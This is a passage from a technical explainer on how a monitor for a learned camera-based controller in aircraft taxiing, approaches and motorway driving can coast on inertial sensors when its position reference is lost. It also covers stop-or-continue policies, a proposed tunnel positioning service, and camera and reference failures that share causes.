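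The airport's two instrument approaches also shared a weakness, although one used ILS and the other GPS. The published procedures prohibited both unless the crew had a local altimeter setting, and the airport's automated weather system was out of service.

### Carrying the position forward

When the reference disappears, the monitor can carry the last good position forward with motion sensors, which engineers call coasting. An accelerometer measures sideways acceleration. Adding up the acceleration over time gives the sideways speed, and adding up the speed gives the position. If the accelerometer has a constant error, or bias, b, the position error after a time t is

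position error = ½ × b × t²

Engineers state the bias in thousandths (mg) or millionths (µg) of the acceleration of gravity, 9.81 metres per second squared. An inexpensive sensor might have a bias of 1 mg, while an airliner's sensor has one closer to 50 µg.

| Time without a reference | Error from 1 mg | Error from 50 µg |
|---|---|---|
| 10 s | 0.5 m | 0.02 m |
| 60 s | 18 m | 0.9 m |
| 5 min | 441 m | 22 m |

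A small tilt error has the same effect as an accelerometer bias. If the system's estimate of down is off by 0.06 degrees, the sideways accelerometer picks up about a thousandth of gravity, or 1 mg.

The monitor also needs the vehicle's sideways speed at the moment of the loss. If it calculates this from wheel speed and heading, a heading error adds a position error of speed × sin(heading error) × t. After a minute, a heading error of half a degree adds 2.6 metres for an aircraft taxiing at 5 metres per second and 16 metres for a car travelling at 30 metres per second.

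The protection level during the gap is then

protection level = level at the loss + speed × sin(heading error) × t + ½ × b × t²

The monitor can coast until this exceeds the alert limit. The next table uses a heading error of 0.5 degrees for taxiing and 0.1 degrees for the other cases. The 15-metre taxiing limit comes from the earlier boundary test, for an aircraft within 1.5 metres of the centreline. The 1.5-metre limit is for checking Boeing's tracking requirement.

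| Operation | Alert limit | Protection level at the loss | Coasting time with 1 mg | Coasting time with 50 µg |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Taxiing at 5 m/s, staying on the runway | 15 m | 1.5 m | 48 s | 162 s |
| Taxiing at 5 m/s, tracking the centreline | 1.5 m | 0.5 m | 11 s | 21 s |
| Category I approach at 70 m/s | 40 m | 15 m | 60 s | 156 s |
| Motorway at 30 m/s, ordinary start | 0.57 m | 0.40 m | 2.6 s | 3.2 s |
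| Motorway at 30 m/s, very accurate start | 0.57 m | 0.10 m | 5.8 s | 8.6 s |

Coasting easily covers the 6-second gaps between markers, even with the cheaper sensor. It can also cover most of an approach, because an aircraft 10 kilometres out at 70 metres per second is 143 seconds from the runway. But it cannot cover an ordinary road tunnel, because even in the best motorway case the monitor can confirm that the car is in its lane for only about 260 metres.

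For the car, an accelerometer twenty times better adds less than a second in the ordinary case, because heading error accounts for nearly all of the allowed error. A more accurate heading, a map match, or a painted line that a non-learned method can read would help much more.

These times are valid only if the biases and heading errors in the formula are upper bounds. If 1 mg is only a typical bias and the actual bias could be five times larger, the first coasting time falls from 48 seconds to 23. A monitor can estimate the bias while the reference is available and then subtract it. This works well unless the reference was drifting slowly before it disappeared, which would corrupt the estimate. The Collins design used its inertial monitor last, so these limits apply once both the satellite signals and the painted line are unusable.

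### Stopping, slowing, coasting or carrying on

Suppose that in 1,000 taxi trips the monitor loses its reference 100 times. Eighty losses last 5 seconds, fifteen last 30 seconds and five last 5 minutes. These figures are made up, but the pattern of many short gaps and a few long ones is realistic.

| Policy | Stops | Time on coasting | Time with no position check |
|---|---|---|---|
| Switch to the fallback at once | 100 | None | None |
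| Slow to half speed and continue | 0 | None | 39 minutes or more |
| Coast for up to 45 s, then stop | 5 | 18 minutes | None |
| Continue at normal speed | 0 | None | 39 minutes |

Coasting avoids 95 of the 100 stops and never leaves the aircraft unchecked, but the check gets stricter as the gap continues. At first the aircraft could be 15 metres off the centreline before the monitor stopped it. After 45 seconds it could be only about 3 metres off, because the protection level has grown and reduced the allowed deviation.

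Whether it is reasonable to continue without a check depends on the camera controller's failure rate. If it makes a dangerous error once in 100 hours, the 39 unmonitored minutes would contain 0.0065 such errors per 1,000 trips. Switching at once would prevent these errors but cause 100 stops. If each stop had more than about a 1 in 15,000 chance of causing an equally serious accident, stopping would be more dangerous than continuing.

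That calculation comes out differently for a worse controller. The retrained TaxiNet left the runway in 0.6% of half-minute runs, some of which started well off the centreline. At that rate, the same 39 minutes would include about one departure in every 2,000 trips. Continuing would then be safer only if the risk from a stop were more than about 1 in 200. Developers therefore need to measure both the controller's failure rate and the danger of a stop, and few of the experiments described earlier measured either in a form that would show which policy is safer.

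Slowing down reduces the damage a wrong steering command can do before the brakes act, but it works much better when the reference is lost for a period of time than when it is missing in a particular place. While a beam is disturbed, for example, a slower aircraft covers less ground before the reference returns. But if the reference is missing along the stretch beside a hangar, a slower aircraft spends longer without it. With the 1 mg sensor, halving the taxiing speed extends the coasting time only from 48 seconds to 50, so the distance the aircraft can coast falls from 241 metres to 126. An aircraft that could have coasted past the hangar at normal speed might have to stop beside it.

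A fixed coasting time is simple to test but doesn't account for how accurate the position was when the gap began. In the motorway cases, the more accurate starting position more than doubles the coasting time. Calculating the protection level continuously and stopping when it reaches the alert limit uses the available time better, and also works when the vehicle changes speed during the gap.

A car that stops in a tunnel may block a lane that has no hard shoulder, and the driver behind may see it late. It is better to avoid having to stop there. The map shows the tunnel in advance, so the system can slow down, hand over to an attentive driver or choose another route before the entrance. If it unexpectedly loses its reference inside, continuing to the exit at reduced speed may be less dangerous than stopping, provided it still has another way to check the lane.

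Abandoning a landing also burns fuel, returns the aircraft to the traffic and requires it to follow a safe climb path, possibly without the reference it has just lost. The choice depends heavily on height. Over the last 17 seconds, from 200 feet down, coasting with the 1 mg sensor adds only about 3.5 metres of sideways uncertainty. But if the protection level was already 15 metres, the total is 18.5 metres. The edge of a 45-metre-wide runway is 22.5 metres from the centreline, which leaves 4 metres, and an aircraft whose outer wheels are 3 metres from its centre needs 3 of those. The problem in that case is the quality of the reference before the loss, which the monitor should have flagged at a much greater height.

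Handing control to a person also has a drawback, because a crew that has been watching a camera controller would take over just as its workload rises. Writing for EASA in *GNSS Jamming and Spoofing*, Franklin (2026) explains that pilots' workload rises quickly when they have to compare several navigation sources and change procedures, often in busy airspace or bad weather.

### A proposal for road tunnels

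Equipment in the tunnel could supply the missing position instead. *Beyond Dead Reckoning* (Saad Saoud, Rakha and colleagues, 2026) proposes a service that tracks each vehicle through a tunnel, starting from a satellite position at the entrance. An optical fibre along the road picks up the vibrations of passing vehicles (distributed acoustic sensing), while fixed cameras identify each vehicle and its lane. A roadside computer combines these data with the vehicle's own motion sensor readings and a surveyed map.

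The service sends each vehicle a position along with an error bound, a time stamp and one of three states:

| State | Condition |
|---|---|
| Nominal | The protection level is within the alert limit and all checks pass |
| Degraded | The protection level exceeds the alert limit, or too few sensors are contributing |
| Fallback | The vehicle's identity, the timing or the error bound is invalid |

Saad Saoud and colleagues call the bound a candidate until tests show how often the true error exceeds it. They leave open how to calculate it and report no experiments, so a car could not yet treat "nominal" as assurance that it is in its lane.

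The states would still be a sensible basis for a monitor. In the nominal state, the camera controller could keep control. In the degraded state, the car might slow down and coast for the few seconds its own sensors allow, because a protection level above the alert limit means that the service can no longer confirm which lane the car is in. In the fallback state, the monitor should ignore the service, because a position with an invalid identity may be an accurate position for the car in the next lane.

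The fibre mainly measures distance along the tunnel, so checking the car's sideways position would depend on the fixed cameras. Given the coasting times above, a car at 30 metres per second would need a new sideways position every 80 to 260 metres. The software that recognises vehicles in the fixed cameras' images may well include a neural network, and smoke could blind those cameras and the car's camera together. The service would then be a weak independent reference in one of the worst situations for a car.

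The proposal is also careful about the satellite signal at the exit. The service first compares each returning position with the position it has been carrying forward:

d² = difference² ÷ (variance of the satellite position + variance of the tunnel position)

This formula for d² is one-dimensional and assumes independent errors. The service accepts the satellite position only after d² has stayed below a threshold for several measurements in a row and the position fits the map and the vehicle's movement. Suppose the standard deviation is 3 metres for the tunnel position and 1 metre for the satellite position, and the threshold is 9. A difference of 6 metres between the two positions gives a d² of 3.6 and passes, while a difference of 15 metres gives 22.5 and fails.

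A steady satellite error of 8 metres gives 6.4, so it would also pass, however many measurements the service waits for. A longer gap makes the tunnel position less certain and lets larger errors pass. A monitor that has coasted for a long time therefore needs other evidence, such as a marker at the exit, before it uses the satellite position to check the camera controller again.

### When the camera fails during the gap

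So far, the camera controller has been no more likely to fail during a gap than at any other time. If it fails 1% of the time, the reference is missing 1% of the time and the two are independent, both fail together 0.01% of the time:

chance of both failing = chance of camera failure × chance of reference loss given camera failure

Suppose the camera and the reference each fail 1% of the time. If their failures are independent, both fail at once 0.01% of the time, or 1 hour in 10,000 hours of driving. If conditions that disrupt the camera often remove the reference too, joint failures are more common. With a 30% chance of losing the reference when the camera fails, both fail 0.3% of the time, or 30 hours in 10,000.

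The camera controller and the reference can fail together without either failure causing the other. Suppose a car has a satellite position everywhere except in tunnels, where it spends 1% of its time. If the camera controller fails 30% of the time in tunnels and about 0.7% of the time elsewhere, each source fails about 1% of the time overall, and both fail together 0.3% of the time. The two overall rates alone don't show how often both fail together.

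By the same figures, the camera controller fails 30% of the time when the reference is missing, rather than 1%. Losing the reference would therefore be a reason to suspect the camera, and carrying on without a check would be much riskier. In the taxiing example, a controller that was 30 times as likely to fail during a gap would make about 0.2 dangerous errors per 1,000 trips in the 39 unmonitored minutes, up from 0.0065.

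A joint failure is harmless if the monitor switches to the fallback whenever the reference is lost and the fallback only brakes. The missing reference triggers the stop, so the monitor doesn't have to detect the camera failure. A joint failure is dangerous when the monitor coasts past its limit, when it lets the camera controller continue, or when the fallback needs the missing position to steer.

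### Which references share causes with the camera

A good reference for a camera controller keeps working in the conditions that trouble cameras.

| Condition | Likely to fail along with the camera controller | Likely to keep working |
|---|---|---|
| Fog or smoke | Markers, runway corners, fixed roadside cameras | Satellites, ILS, motion sensors |
| Tunnel with a sudden change of light | Satellites | Motion sensors, well-lit markers |
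| Power failure on the vehicle | Everything on the same supply | Equipment with its own battery |
| Power failure at an airport at night | ILS, ground-based augmentation, markers that need lighting | Satellites, motion sensors |

Fog does not weaken satellite signals, and it can make an ILS more dependable because air traffic controllers then protect the beam. But fog does obscure markers, so they can fail at the same time as the network, especially if both rely on the same camera.

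Radio interference, such as that from the May 2024 storm, removes the satellite reference across a region but doesn't affect the camera. Coasting or continuing slowly is therefore more reasonable than in a tunnel, and it avoids stopping every vehicle in the region at once.

A shared power supply is easy to overlook because comparisons of sensors leave it out. A camera, a satellite receiver and an inertial unit fail for different reasons, but one blown fuse can disable all three if they share a circuit. At an airport, the ILS transmitter and the runway lights that a camera needs at night may depend on the same mains supply. Airports normally have standby power, but both can still fail together if they rely on the same generator or switch.

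Sources that look separate can also depend on the same time signal. Suppose the camera computer and the reference receiver both take their time from satellites. Losing the signal does little harm at first, because even a cheap clock that drifts by 10 parts per million is only 18 milliseconds out after half an hour. An aircraft on approach moves 1.3 metres in those 18 milliseconds. A false satellite time is more serious. If it shifts the receiver's clock by one second but not the camera's, the two positions will differ by 70 metres along the approach, and the monitor will report a conflict even though both sources are right.

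Interference with satellite signals could affect ILS indirectly, even though ILS does not need satellites to guide an aircraft. EASA and EUROCONTROL report that, in very severe cases, interference has disrupted the flights that check and calibrate ground-based navigation aids. Long-lasting interference in a region could therefore delay the discovery that an ILS beam has shifted.

Measuring the joint failure rate requires many examples of the camera controller failing. If a developer records 100 independent camera failures and the reference is available in every one, they can be 95% confident that the chance of losing it during a camera failure is below about 3%. If the camera fails 1% of the time, the joint rate could still be 0.03%, three times the figure for a camera and reference that fail independently of each other.

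The recordings also have to come from places where both the camera and the reference are likely to fail. Saad Saoud and colleagues warn that a drive on an open road with the satellite data hidden should not be described as a tunnel experiment. Such a drive can show how fast a coasted position drifts, but the camera still has daylight and clear lane markings, so the results will make joint failures look much rarer than they would be in a real tunnel.
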